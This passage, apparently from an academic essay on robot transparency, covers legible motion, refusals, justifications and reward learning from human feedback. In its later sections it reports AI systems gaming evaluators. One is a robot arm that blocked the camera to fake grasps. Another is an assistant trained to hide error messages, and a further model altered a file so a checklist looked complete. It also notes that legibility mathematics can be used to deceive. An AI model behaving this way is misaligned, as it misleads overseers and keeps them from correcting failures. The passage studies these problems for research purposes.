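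Grastien and colleagues hope that acceptable plans will also communicate the robot's understanding of the rules and its commitment to them. The message from the hill is weaker evidence of that, because a truck with no rule about C would send the same message if it had an old map on which the hill road was the best route to T. The observer could be right that this trip was permissible without knowing what the truck would do with a better map.

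### Whether a robot should have to look innocent

Plutarch tells how a man in disguise got into Julius Caesar's house during a religious ceremony for women, apparently to see Caesar's wife, Pompeia. Caesar divorced her. He said he knew of nothing she had done, but his wife ought to be above suspicion. The title of the philosopher Julia Driver's 1992 article, *Caesar's wife: On the moral significance of appearing good*, alludes to this story. The story is a good test for Benn and Grastien's constraint because the demand on Pompeia seems unfair. She may have done nothing wrong, and someone else made her look guilty.

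The demand is more reasonable when an agent could easily have avoided looking guilty and others have to deal with the consequences. If the truck takes the B1 road, its owner saves 1, but an inspector may have to stop and search it, and people who live in C may worry about what is passing their homes. Other drivers who think the truck carried its package through C may also take the rule less seriously. The owner should consider these effects even if the truck has broken no rule.

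In some cases, how an act looks is part of what makes it right. Buss, in *Appearing Respectful*, observes that moral philosophers and experts on manners both insist on respect and dignity. A robot that waits outside a patient's room until she is dressed is respecting her privacy. If she thinks it has broken down, she will not feel respected. A short spoken explanation would prevent this misunderstanding.

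There can't be a strict duty never to look guilty. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is good even for a perfectly just man who appears in every way to be unjust. McCarthy (1996), in *Keeping up appearances*, notes that Socrates hints that there is something contrived about this man but seems willing to answer anyway. If looking unjust always breached a duty, this man could not be perfectly just. It makes more sense to say that an agent has a reason to avoid a misleading appearance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how much harm the appearance would cause and how easy it is to prevent.

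This is a good reason to keep "acceptable" separate from "permissible", as Grastien and colleagues do. If the truck takes the B1 road, residents of C can complain that nobody told them where the package went, but not that it went through C. Merging the two would also start a regress, because a rule against appearing to break rules would itself be a rule that the robot would have to avoid appearing to break.

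Observers may also be prejudiced. Suppose a security guard finds any delivery to a refugee hostel suspicious. A robot that had to look innocent to him might deliver there less often, or only when other staff were watching, and the residents would get worse service because of his prejudice. Designers could instead consider what a reasonable person would infer from the same evidence. The guard might still stop the robot, but that would be a reason to retrain him. Benn and Grastien's adjustment for risk attitudes needs similar care, because the people whose attitudes count may not be those who wait longer for deliveries.

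Even when the observer is reasonable, making an innocent act look innocent is sometimes not worth it. An extra 1 for a parcel may be trivial, but a robot carrying adrenaline to a patient who has stopped breathing should take the fastest permissible corridor, however suspicious it looks. There may also be easier ways to inform the observer. A reliable timestamp on the B1 message would usually have been enough, because a truck that reaches B1 soon after leaving D cannot already have been through C and T.

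Openness can also conflict with privacy. If the robot displayed the names of the drug and the patient, the nurse would have no doubts, but every visitor in the corridor could read them too. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (2018) describes planning for a robot whose designers specify what an observer may learn from its behaviour and from any part of its plan they disclose. A hospital might want to let nurses learn that an errand is authorised but not who the drug is for.

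The observer may also misjudge the robot's costs. Suppose she doesn't know how much power the truck needs to climb the hill and thinks the hill road costs 6 in both directions. By her figures, the forbidden trip with a message from the hill costs 11, the same as the permissible one. The truck's owner has spent an extra 1, but the observer is still unsure. To avoid this, the planner would have to use the costs as she sees them, so it would need a model of her beliefs as well as a map.

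Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, make a related assumption about shared knowledge. Their program joins a society without knowing its norms and tries to infer them from other agents' behaviour. It works out an agent's goal, lists the other ways the agent could have reached it, and notes what the agent never does. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never go through London, although they could, a ban on doing so remains a possible norm. The method assumes that everyone has the same information about the available routes and their natural advantages and disadvantages, such as potholes on a road. An observer who didn't know about the potholes might think the road was forbidden.

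A robot that avoids looking guilty could mislead this program even if the program had all the costs right. If every truck took the hill road to look innocent, the program would keep a ban on the B1 road as a possible norm, although no such ban exists. People might draw the same conclusion. A truck that took the B1 road for an ordinary reason, such as ice on the hill, would then attract more suspicion than it would have before the others started avoiding that road.

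## Showing intentions and giving reasons during interaction

To find an acceptable plan, the truck's planner chose the whole route in advance, and the observer could only interpret the evidence the truck left. A robot that works beside people can respond to them as it goes. It can make its movements show what it is reaching for, check what people mean, refuse an order and explain itself afterwards. What people learn depends on the method. For example, a movement that makes the robot's goal obvious may reveal nothing about its rules.

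### Movement that reveals a goal

Suppose the hospital robot reaches towards a shelf with a bottle of saline on the left and a bottle of sedative on the right. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two qualities that its movement might have. Someone who already knows that it is after the sedative will expect its arm to take a certain path, and the motion is predictable if it matches that expectation. Someone who doesn't know has to work out the goal from the first part of the movement, and the motion is legible if she can do this quickly and correctly. Roboticists often described legibility as an effect of predictable movement. Dragan and colleagues argue that the two are different and often conflict, because one observer reasons from the goal to the path and the other from the path to the goal:

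- Predictable motion maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the whole path for an observer who knows the goal.
- Legible motion maximises P(goal | path so far), the probability of the true goal for an observer who has seen only the beginning. Early moments carry more weight, since a correct guess is more useful then.

Both probabilities depend on what observers expect. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect efficient movement, so a path is less probable the more it costs. If C is the cost of a movement, the observer's estimate is

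P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp[C(start to goal) − C(path so far) − C(here to goal)]

The expression in square brackets is zero if the robot is still on the optimal path to that goal, and becomes more negative the further it has strayed. The sign ∝ means that the results for all the goals still need rescaling to add up to 1.

In an invented example, each extra 3 centimetres of length halves a path's probability. Two bottles are 50 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, the saline 10 centimetres to the left and the sedative 10 centimetres to the right. The hand moves straight towards the sedative. Halfway there, it is 25.5 centimetres from the sedative and 29.2 from the saline, so a nurse who started at 50% should now be 70% sure that it is reaching for the sedative. If the hand had swung out to the right, it could have been the same distance from the sedative but 35.4 centimetres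 from the saline, and she should be 91% sure. The curved path is therefore more legible. It is also less predictable, because it is 3.7 centimetres longer and so less than half as probable as the straight path to someone who already knew the goal.

Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict, and supported their models of how observers reason. However, a robot can exaggerate its motion too much. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a path could depart from what people expect. In studies with novice users, legibility rose significantly within this limit, but beyond it the movement became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intention. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) included a test of physical collaboration between people and a robot, in which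 predictable and legible motion appeared to improve performance and increase people's trust in the robot and their comfort.

Legible movement reduces doubt only about the robot's physical goal. If the scanner has misread the sedative's label as "saline", a legible arm movement will still show the nurse that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. She will know that it is about to take a sedative, but may wrongly assume that it intends to take one. She also can't tell from the movement whether a doctor ordered the drug. However, she has time to stop the robot before it takes the bottle, and can do so without knowing its reasons.

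The same calculation can help a robot mislead people. If its hand first swung left by the same amount, the nurse would put the probability of the sedative at only 9%, and she might look away before the hand crossed over. Dragan's 2015 work extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. Planning researchers call behaviour obfuscatory if it stays consistent with several goals, so that an observer can't tell which is real. A nurse who relies on the robot's movements therefore also relies on the people who decided what its planner should maximise.

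A robot that plans legible movement needs a model of the person watching. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether a language model could take that person's place. They described 20 situations to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and asked whether a human observer would find the robot's behaviour, for example, legible or predictable. Both models did very well on the plain descriptions but failed after small changes that should have made no difference, such as added irrelevant details. In a version with a physical robot, one such detail was a label on its head reading that it was not legible, in print too small for an observer to read. Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Designers who want to use a language model in place of a human observer should repeat the test, because a robot that wrongly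 assumes people can read such a label will also misjudge what they can infer.

### Choosing what to communicate

The nurse may also need to know what the robot has noticed, what it believes about the ward and what it is unable to do. In *Understandable robots*, Hellström and Bensch (2018) count all of these, along with the robot's intentions, as part of understanding a robot. They use the term "communicative actions" for the ways a robot can support a person's understanding of it. A light, a gesture or a sentence could each be a communicative action.

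In their model, the robot tries to reduce the mismatch between its own state and what it infers the person thinks that state is. Suppose it is taking saline to ward 4, and the nurse thinks it is going to ward 6. If it correctly infers her mistake, it can tell her where it is going. If it wrongly infers that she knows, it finds no mismatch and stays silent. The robot can therefore follow the model exactly and still leave her misinformed, because it has only partial evidence about what she thinks. *Enhancing robot understandability* studies how people's behaviour indicates such a mismatch. For instance, a nurse who steps in front of the robot and peers into its tray probably doesn't know what it is doing.

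The most useful message is sometimes a fact about the surroundings rather than a statement of the robot's goal. When the nurse saw the robot turn into the back corridor, her estimate of the chance that its errand was forbidden rose from 5% to about 17%. The announcement "I am delivering medicine" would barely lower it, since a robot on a forbidden errand would also be carrying medicine somewhere. If the robot said "cleaners have closed the main corridor", and she heard and believed it, her estimate should return to 5% because the closure would explain the detour. A robot that assumes every message gets through would treat her as informed even if a trolley had drowned out the message.

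### Questions that suggest willingness

Speech can also give people a false impression of a robot's rules. Jackson and Williams showed this with the question about whose phone to break, and in later work they use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain why an apparently neutral question has this effect. On Grice's account, cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information that they need. If a robot asks the question even though it would refuse to break either phone, listeners assume that the answer matters, and therefore that the robot would break at least one of the phones.

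If a robot asks a clarifying question about a forbidden order, refusing afterwards doesn't fully correct the impression that it was willing to obey. In one of their examples, a person orders a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. The robot asks whether he means Alice or Bob. He says Alice, and the robot replies that it cannot punch Alice because that is forbidden. A bystander still has some reason to think that it would have punched Bob.

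Their solution, which is to judge every reading of the command before replying, has three steps:

1. List each reading that fits the command and the robot's surroundings.
2. Simulate each reading in a copy of the robot's model of the world, and record any reason against it, such as a forbidden action, a forbidden result or something the robot can't do.
3. If no reading passes, explain what is wrong with each one. If exactly one passes, announce that reading and begin. If several pass, ask the speaker to choose among those and leave out the rest.

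In a demonstration, the rules forbade a simulated robot from destroying anything or fetching a fragile vase. When someone told it to destroy "the notebook" and there were two notebooks, it refused to destroy either. When someone told it to get "the vase", it said it was assuming the person meant the plastic vase, because it could not get the fragile one, and began to fetch the plastic one.

The simulation contains only what the robot knows. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the speaker might have meant a third vase that the robot couldn't see. They don't think this matters much in ordinary cases, because the robot has checked that the action it chose is permissible, but they suggest that the robot ask for confirmation if a wrong guess could have very serious consequences. The permissibility check can fail for the same reason. If a bottle of sedative is mislabelled as saline, the robot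 can simulate giving it to a patient and find nothing wrong. Announcing the assumption helps, since a nurse who hears "I am assuming you want me to give him the saline" may notice that the robot is about to pick up the wrong bottle.

Jackson and Williams tested the refusal with 80 people in the United States. Each watched one of two videos in which a man arrives at an office, learns he is alone and asks the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box" for him. There are two cash boxes. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green one or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden.

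Viewers who heard the question thought Pepper would consider the theft more permissible than viewers who heard the refusal did. The Bayes factor for this difference was 12,924, which means the data were 12,924 times as probable if the refusal lowered the ratings as they were if it made no difference. The two groups also differed in their own opinions of whether Pepper could permissibly steal the box (Bayes factor 18.7). Those who heard the refusal found Pepper's reply more appropriate (7,691) and Pepper more intelligent (798). These Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence for each difference is, not how large the difference is.

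Viewers saw Pepper refuse in only one of the two versions, because the video with the question ended before the man chose a box. Jackson and Williams doubt that a later refusal would have removed the difference, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask people for their opinion of the theft before showing the video, so it's unclear whether the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or the question weakened it.

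Even so, the result shows that people who judge a robot by how it talks can blame it for the wrong thing. The same rule forbade theft in both cases, so a viewer who blamed the first robot for being ready to steal would have been wrong about its disposition. The fault was the order in which its software ran two checks.

### What a refusal should state

A robot that simply says "I can't do that" leaves its reason open. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, describe five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

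- knowledge: the robot knows how to carry out the order;
- capacity: it is physically able to;
- priority and timing: it is able to do so now;
- social role: its role obliges it to do this for this person;
- permissibility: the action would violate no norm.

When a robot refuses a request, what the person can do next depends on which condition was not met. If a visitor asks a hospital robot for a sedative and it says its tray is full, he may come back when the tray is empty. If it says only a doctor can order one, he knows he needs to ask a doctor.

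A robot sometimes has two reasons to refuse an order. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a woman who tells a robot to fetch a colleague's backpack so that she can guess his laptop password. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are also too weak to carry the backpack. If the robot mentions only its arms, she may infer that a stronger robot would help, but if it mentions only that helping would be wrong, she may overestimate its strength. Giving both reasons takes longer and could make the moral one sound less serious.

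To find out how people prefer a robot to refuse orders, Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos of a small robot standing between a person who was awake and one who was asleep. The person who was awake ordered the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. Pushing it was somewhat difficult for the robot, and throwing it was nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine possible orders, watched four possible refusals of each and chose the best.

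| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Both reasons | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| Its inability only | 13 | 4% |

About 89% of the choices included the moral reason. The split was similar regardless of how harmful the order was or how hard it was to carry out. Some participants thought the robot's aim should not affect whether it throws liquid at someone. Others wanted both reasons because they would help people understand the robot better or discourage them from asking again.

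Hanson and colleagues conclude that refusals should always include the moral reason and should mention inability selectively. The first recommendation has good support, at least for clearly wrong orders. The second is less certain because participants had already read what the robot found difficult, so they learned little from its statement about its abilities, whereas a stranger would not have that background. The experiment also measured which refusal people liked, and people can like a reply that gives them a mistaken idea of what the robot can do.

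The tone of a refusal also affects how people see the robot. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos in which a robot teaches two humans a board game. When one player leaves the room, the other asks the robot for a hint or asks it to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot replies with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh a response to the hint request, and this was the only combination that clearly made them like the robot less. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question not harsh enough for the wallet request.

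Neither reply changed how permissible people thought the request was. Briggs and colleagues suspect this is because neither implied that the robot would eventually comply. A polite question can therefore be safe if it challenges the request, whereas asking how to carry out the request may suggest consent. Cultures differ in what they find rude, so designers can't use a single American sample to choose the right tone for every ward.

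### Justifications after the act

Some disagreements arise only once the robot has acted. Suppose it interrupts a routine delivery of painkillers to take adrenaline to a patient who has stopped breathing, and the patient expecting the painkillers waits an hour. The robot could explain why it left by telling her that a higher-priority request arrived. It could also tell her that someone's life was at risk, and that saving a life comes before delivering medicine on time. This second answer is a justification because it names the value that the action served.

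According to Hanson and colleagues, Malle and Phillips found in 2023 that robots kept more trust and received less blame when they justified their choices in moral dilemmas by appealing to norms. Correct causal explanations that mentioned no norm did not have this effect. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with a total of 3,596 participants. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

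That last finding suggests that people were not simply changing their minds about the act. A justification shows an observer that the robot considered something she also cares about, even if she would have ranked the two norms differently. It may also persuade her that the robot is competent and will act consistently. But if reciting a norm makes people trust a robot more, manufacturers have a reason to make their robots recite norms even when those norms played no part in the decision. A false story about an emergency would probably reassure the patient who didn't get her painkillers just as much as a true one.

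A more systematic way to give moral reasons comes from Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. Their program checks a plan against one of three principles:

- deontology: the plan contains no action that is bad in itself;
- utilitarianism: no reachable outcome is better than the one the plan leads to;
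- do no harm: the plan causes nothing bad that is still the case at the end.

If a plan contains two actions that are bad in themselves, each is a sufficient reason to call the plan impermissible under deontology. Someone who hears about only one might remove it and wrongly think the plan is now permissible. The program can therefore report the necessary reasons, which here means both actions.

A user can also ask why the robot chose its plan over another. The user names the alternative and a principle, and the program looks for a plan that satisfies both. If none exists, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes the alternative and explains why that plan is impermissible. In the trolley problem, a railway worker asks why the program told him not to pull the lever, and chooses the principle of doing no harm. The program replies that his action would cause one death if he pulled the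 lever, but would not cause the five deaths if he did nothing. When he asks again using utilitarianism, it replies that pulling the lever is permissible because it saves more lives.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a robot's moral judgements. They analysed answers from 245 people, who read one explanation of the robot's judgement about the lever and then predicted its judgement about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The explanation significantly affected their predictions. People who read that pulling a lever is not inherently bad were less likely to expect the robot to approve of the push than people who read that saving five lives is better than saving one. Participants evidently inferred a principle from the first case and applied it to the second. Adding a comparison with the alternative action did not significantly improve predictions,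 perhaps because people make that comparison themselves.

The study used only two closely related dilemmas, and plans that take hours to carry out in a hospital would be harder to predict from a single sentence. The study also does not show whether a robot would follow the principle in its explanation.

### Whether the stated reason made a difference

The reason a robot gives for its behaviour can be true without having influenced what it did. Krarup and colleagues' program will assess the same plan under whichever of the three principles the user names, so a plan that a robot chose purely to save time may be permissible under all of them. A principle influences the robot's choice if engineers first use it to exclude plans. If they use it only to describe the plan afterwards, the nurse learns that this plan is compatible with the principle but should not assume that the next one will be.

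In Jackson and Williams's system, the link is much closer. When the robot refuses, it gives the reasons its simulation recorded when each reading failed, so an engineer can trace them from the check to the spoken sentence. But an order can fail for two reasons at once, as with the backpack. To find out whether the moral reason would have been enough, testers could give the robot stronger arms and repeat the order. If it then fetches the backpack, the moral reason it gave, "it would be wrong", was true of the order but hadn't stopped the robot.

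People may respond strongly to a robot's stated reasons even when those reasons had no influence on its behaviour. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down a tower of red cans it had just built. The robot objected, and if they insisted, it showed increasing distress. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had run out of objections. A hidden experimenter was controlling the robot, which made no moral decisions of its own. Its protests came from the experimenters' script, and participants could not have known this from its behaviour.

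Robots that learn their behaviour raise a less deliberate version of this problem. Briggs and colleagues point out that a system which only learns to imitate people or satisfy their preferences has no explicit principle to cite. They also warned in 2021 against letting language models such as GPT-3 write a robot's refusals, because such models produce plausible text whether or not it is accurate. Language models have improved greatly since then, and some now help control robots. A vision-language-action model is a single learned network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Some of these systems also write out their reasoning before they move. Better writing makes a stated reason more convincing, but it doesn't show that the reason guided the movement.

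Testers can check whether a robot's stated reason explains its behaviour by changing one fact at a time, as with the robot that avoided the children's ward. In an invented example, a robot with a learned controller stops outside a patient's half-closed door and says it is waiting because she is asleep. It waits in 90 of 100 trials. When the testers wake her but leave the door half-closed, it still waits 88 times. When they let her sleep but open the door fully, it waits only 10 times. The patient really was asleep in the first trials, but the door explains the robot's behaviour far better. If the hospital trusts the robot's explanation and fits wider doors, the robot may stop waiting and disturb her sleep.

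If the system writes its reasoning before it moves, testers can also edit that text. For example, they can replace "the patient is asleep" with "the patient is awake" and leave the camera images unchanged. If the robot moves exactly as before, the sentence probably had little influence. If it now enters the room, the sentence had some influence, although the testers still don't know why the system wrote it. Researchers running similar tests on language models that only answer questions have found that a model can change its answer because of a planted hint without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. These results may not carry over to movement, so a robot's makers would have to measure how often this happens in their robot.

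A nurse can't test a robot repeatedly in a corridor, but she can check a reason that refers to something outside it. If the robot says that a named doctor ordered the medicine at ten o'clock, she can confirm this by calling the pharmacy. The errand is then permissible even if the order was not what caused the robot to act. She has no such record to check if the robot says only that it cares about patient safety. Before letting it make the next delivery unchecked, she would still want to know what caused it to act, and for that she needs the engineers' tests or the robot's stored data.

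## When a robot is rewarded for looking right

Sometimes a robot acts as it does because people who watched it earlier approved. In 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements of video clips to train simulated robots. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as tricking the evaluators. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

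The training method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, repeats three steps:

1. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal.
2. A program looks for the reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, that best explains the person's choices so far.
3. The robot learns by trial and error to behave in ways that this rule scores highly.

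Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, report that people gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings. Nothing in these steps checked whether the hand was holding anything. Hand positions that looked like a grasp scored well, so training made them more common. The arm didn't need any information about cameras or people for this to happen.

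### Scoring a belief

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what this kind of training produces when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. In the paper's model, she uses what she observes to infer what happened, then scores the behaviour on that basis, but the trained system sees the full state of the world.

Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she then gives to each course of events s′ that might have occurred. The value as it appears to her is

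Gₒ(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its true value J(π) is the average of G over everything it leads to, and its apparent value Jₒ(π) is the average of Gₒ. Ordinary training assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that it therefore selects the policy with the highest apparent value, even with unlimited comparisons. They assume that she usually picks the clip she expects to be better and makes more mistakes when two clips are close, which they regard as optimistic because real people are less consistent.

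The evaluator overestimates a course of events by E⁺ = max(0, Gₒ − G) and underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − Gₒ). Writing Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for the averages under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparison with a reference policy π₀:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the evaluator overestimate more, and it looks better to her. In symbols, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π₀) and Jₒ(π) > Jₒ(π₀).
- Overjustification: the policy makes her underestimate less, but it is actually worse. In symbols, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π₀) and J(π) < J(π₀).

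They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but the student gets no advice on what to do next.

Suppose the policy that looks best is not the best, and the best policy does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.)

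### A hidden error message

In one of their examples, a software assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can attempt the CUDA installation openly, attempt it with error messages switched off, or stop after the driver. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure.

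Installing the driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
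| Attempts CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A hidden failure has a true reward of −5, but the evaluator values a silent log at −2 because the assistant may have stopped. Training therefore selects the policy of hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. It stops favouring this policy only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained assistants with a simulated evaluator and varied how suspicious she was, the assistants' behaviour changed at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

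But a very suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure will score stopping at −4.4. Training then selects the open attempt, so the assistant tries an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything.

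### A hand in front of a cup

Suspicion may not help at all if a failure looks exactly like a success. Suppose a robot arm can follow one of two policies for picking up a cup. Policy A grasps the cup in 70% of trials, and the evaluator can see when it misses. Policy B grasps it in 50%, but when it misses, its hand blocks the camera, so it seems to be holding the cup. An unsuspecting evaluator gives 1 for an apparent grasp and 0 for a visible miss. A averages 0.7 and B averages 1.0, so training selects the worse policy.

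Suppose she learns that some grasps are fake, guesses that one in five are, and scores each apparent grasp at 0.8. A now scores 0.56 and B scores 0.8. Any discount she applies equally to all apparent grasps leaves B ahead. In the CUDA case, suspicion could remove the incentive to hide errors because a successful installation left a message that a failure could not produce.

To rank the policies correctly, she would have to know which policy produced each video and how often it succeeds. She would then score B's apparent grasps at 0.5 and A's at 1, giving averages of 0.5 for B and 0.7 for A. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that an evaluator who knows the policy and how the world works, and who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, gives correct scores on average. They call this case unrealistic. Such an evaluator could work out the average without watching any videos, and somebody would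 first have to find out B's success rate some other way.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Designers could also let the evaluator make mistakes and correct for them. If she gives a video 1 because she believes the hand is holding the cup, her score tells the designers what she thinks of holding the cup, even though the hand was empty. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea mathematically. They describe behaviour by features, such as holding the cup or breaking it, which can be present to different degrees. The evaluator attaches the same worth to a feature whether or not she is right about its presence:

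- true value = the sum, over all features, of (actual strength × worth);
- her score = the sum, over all features, of (strength she believes it has × worth).

If the designers know what she believed about each video, they can use her scores to calculate what each feature is worth, then apply those values to what actually happened. In the cup case, holding the cup is worth 1 and not holding it is worth 0, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.5. The training program must detect when the hand is really holding the cup, which is easy in a simulation but might require touch sensors on a physical robot.

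The correction fails for anything the evaluator never notices. Suppose the robot sometimes cracks the side of the cup facing away from the camera. She gives these videos a score of 1, the same as any other grasp. Her scores fit a crack being worth −0.8, but they also fit +5, and with that value the robot would learn to crack cups on purpose. If she sees one crack from behind and gives that video 0.2, the designers can conclude that a crack is worth −0.8. They can then lower the scores of the earlier videos with cracks to 0.2 as well, although she still hasn't noticed those cracks. Lang and Forré make the same point with a security flaw that an evaluator misses in one piece of code and spots in another.

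They prove that her scores determine the value of everything the robot could do if the actual features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the combinations of features she believed she saw. If the designers know nothing else about her values, this condition is also necessary. In practice, she has to notice, at least some of the time, every kind of fault that matters.

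Lang and colleagues found similar ambiguity in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. The human evaluator's feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a value of 10 for both fits her feedback no better than −90 for success with error messages on and 110 for success with them off. With the second pair of values, the assistant would learn to switch off error messages every time.

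In four settings with simulated evaluators, the researchers compared ordinary training with training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three settings, but the researchers attribute one of these results to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth setting, the assistant still learned to hide its errors. The researchers also give a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

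If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about what the evaluator believes cause only small errors in the calculated values. But designers rarely know a real person's beliefs in any detail. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to represent those beliefs. If the evaluator lacks only information, designers could show the model just what she saw while training it on her scores, then use it to evaluate the full record. If she lacks expertise, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator. They haven't tested either proposal. Verma and colleagues found that irrelevant details could mislead a language model standing in for an observer, which is a reason to test the second proposal carefully.

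Improving the evaluator's view is often simpler, as OpenAI did with its white lines. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many easily obtained judgements from partial views with a few from full views, which are harder to obtain.

### Informing an observer or pleasing her

Suppose the arm lifts the cup and turns it towards the camera. It may do this to help the evaluator know more accurately what happened, or to get a higher score from her. If it aims only for a higher score, it would not show her an empty hand, even though that would inform her. This matters morally because the evaluator is trying to correct the robot through her feedback, and she can't correct failures that it keeps from her. Benn and Grastien want robots that act permissibly to look permissible as well, but this kind of training rewards a robot for looking permissible whether or not it acts permissibly.

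Lang and colleagues call behaviour informing if it reduces the evaluator's errors and misleading if it increases them. These terms describe the behaviour's effect, so they don't explain why the robot behaved that way. Training for approval can produce informing behaviour when the truth makes the robot look good. In one of their examples, the trained policy hides bad luck and accepts a penalty to reveal good luck.

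An evaluator who sees only successful grasps can't tell whether the robot is informing her or pleasing her, since either kind of robot would show her a cup it had really grasped. She needs to know what happens when the robot fails. She could check a few randomly chosen apparent grasps with a second camera. Half of policy B's apparent grasps are fake, so there is only about a 3% chance that five checks would all find real ones. She should keep the second camera's results out of the training, or the robot may learn hand positions that fool both cameras.

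More cameras won't help an evaluator who sees everything but doesn't understand it. Lang and Forré describe experiments from 2024 in which language models led people who lacked time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. In another experiment, a model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. In cases like these, someone with more time or expertise would have to do the spot checks.

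Even if the checks reveal many fake grasps, the evaluator still doesn't know why they happen. The camera may just have been in a bad place. Testers can move it and watch the hand. If the hand repeatedly moves to block the new view, the controller is probably using information about the camera's position. If the hand goes to the same place as before, the controller isn't tracking the camera, but training may still have favoured that place because it fooled the evaluator. To find out, engineers could retrain the arm from the same starting point and give the evaluator a better view. If the fake grasps disappear, her mistaken approval probably caused them.

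Whether the 2017 arm deceived anyone depends on the definition. Lang and colleagues follow Park and colleagues in defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The arm could meet this definition without storing anything about the evaluator or intending to fool her. If deception instead requires a robot to give information that conflicts with what it has stored, engineers would have to find out what, if anything, the arm had stored about whether it was holding the object.

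A worker who hides a mistake from his supervisor usually knows what she will conclude. The arm may have had no such knowledge, so its behaviour is a reason to change the training but weak evidence of anything like a guilty intention. The researchers in 2017 may not have foreseen the problem, but a designer who now rewards a robot for what a single camera shows should know that it can happen.

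## Degrees of blame for one agent with limited knowledge

The robot arm that hid its empty hand from the camera may have stored no information about what its evaluator would conclude. Other robots store estimates of the harm they might do, and some computer scientists have proposed formulas that turn such estimates into a degree of blame. These formulas require information about what the agent knew, what else it could have done and sometimes what it valued, but an observer may know none of this.

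### What counts as a cause

An act can cause a harm that would have happened without it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. The obvious test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the act, therefore fails when something else was ready to cause the same harm.

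Structural causal models, whose equations describe how each variable depends on others, allow a better test. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use these equations for the bottle:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
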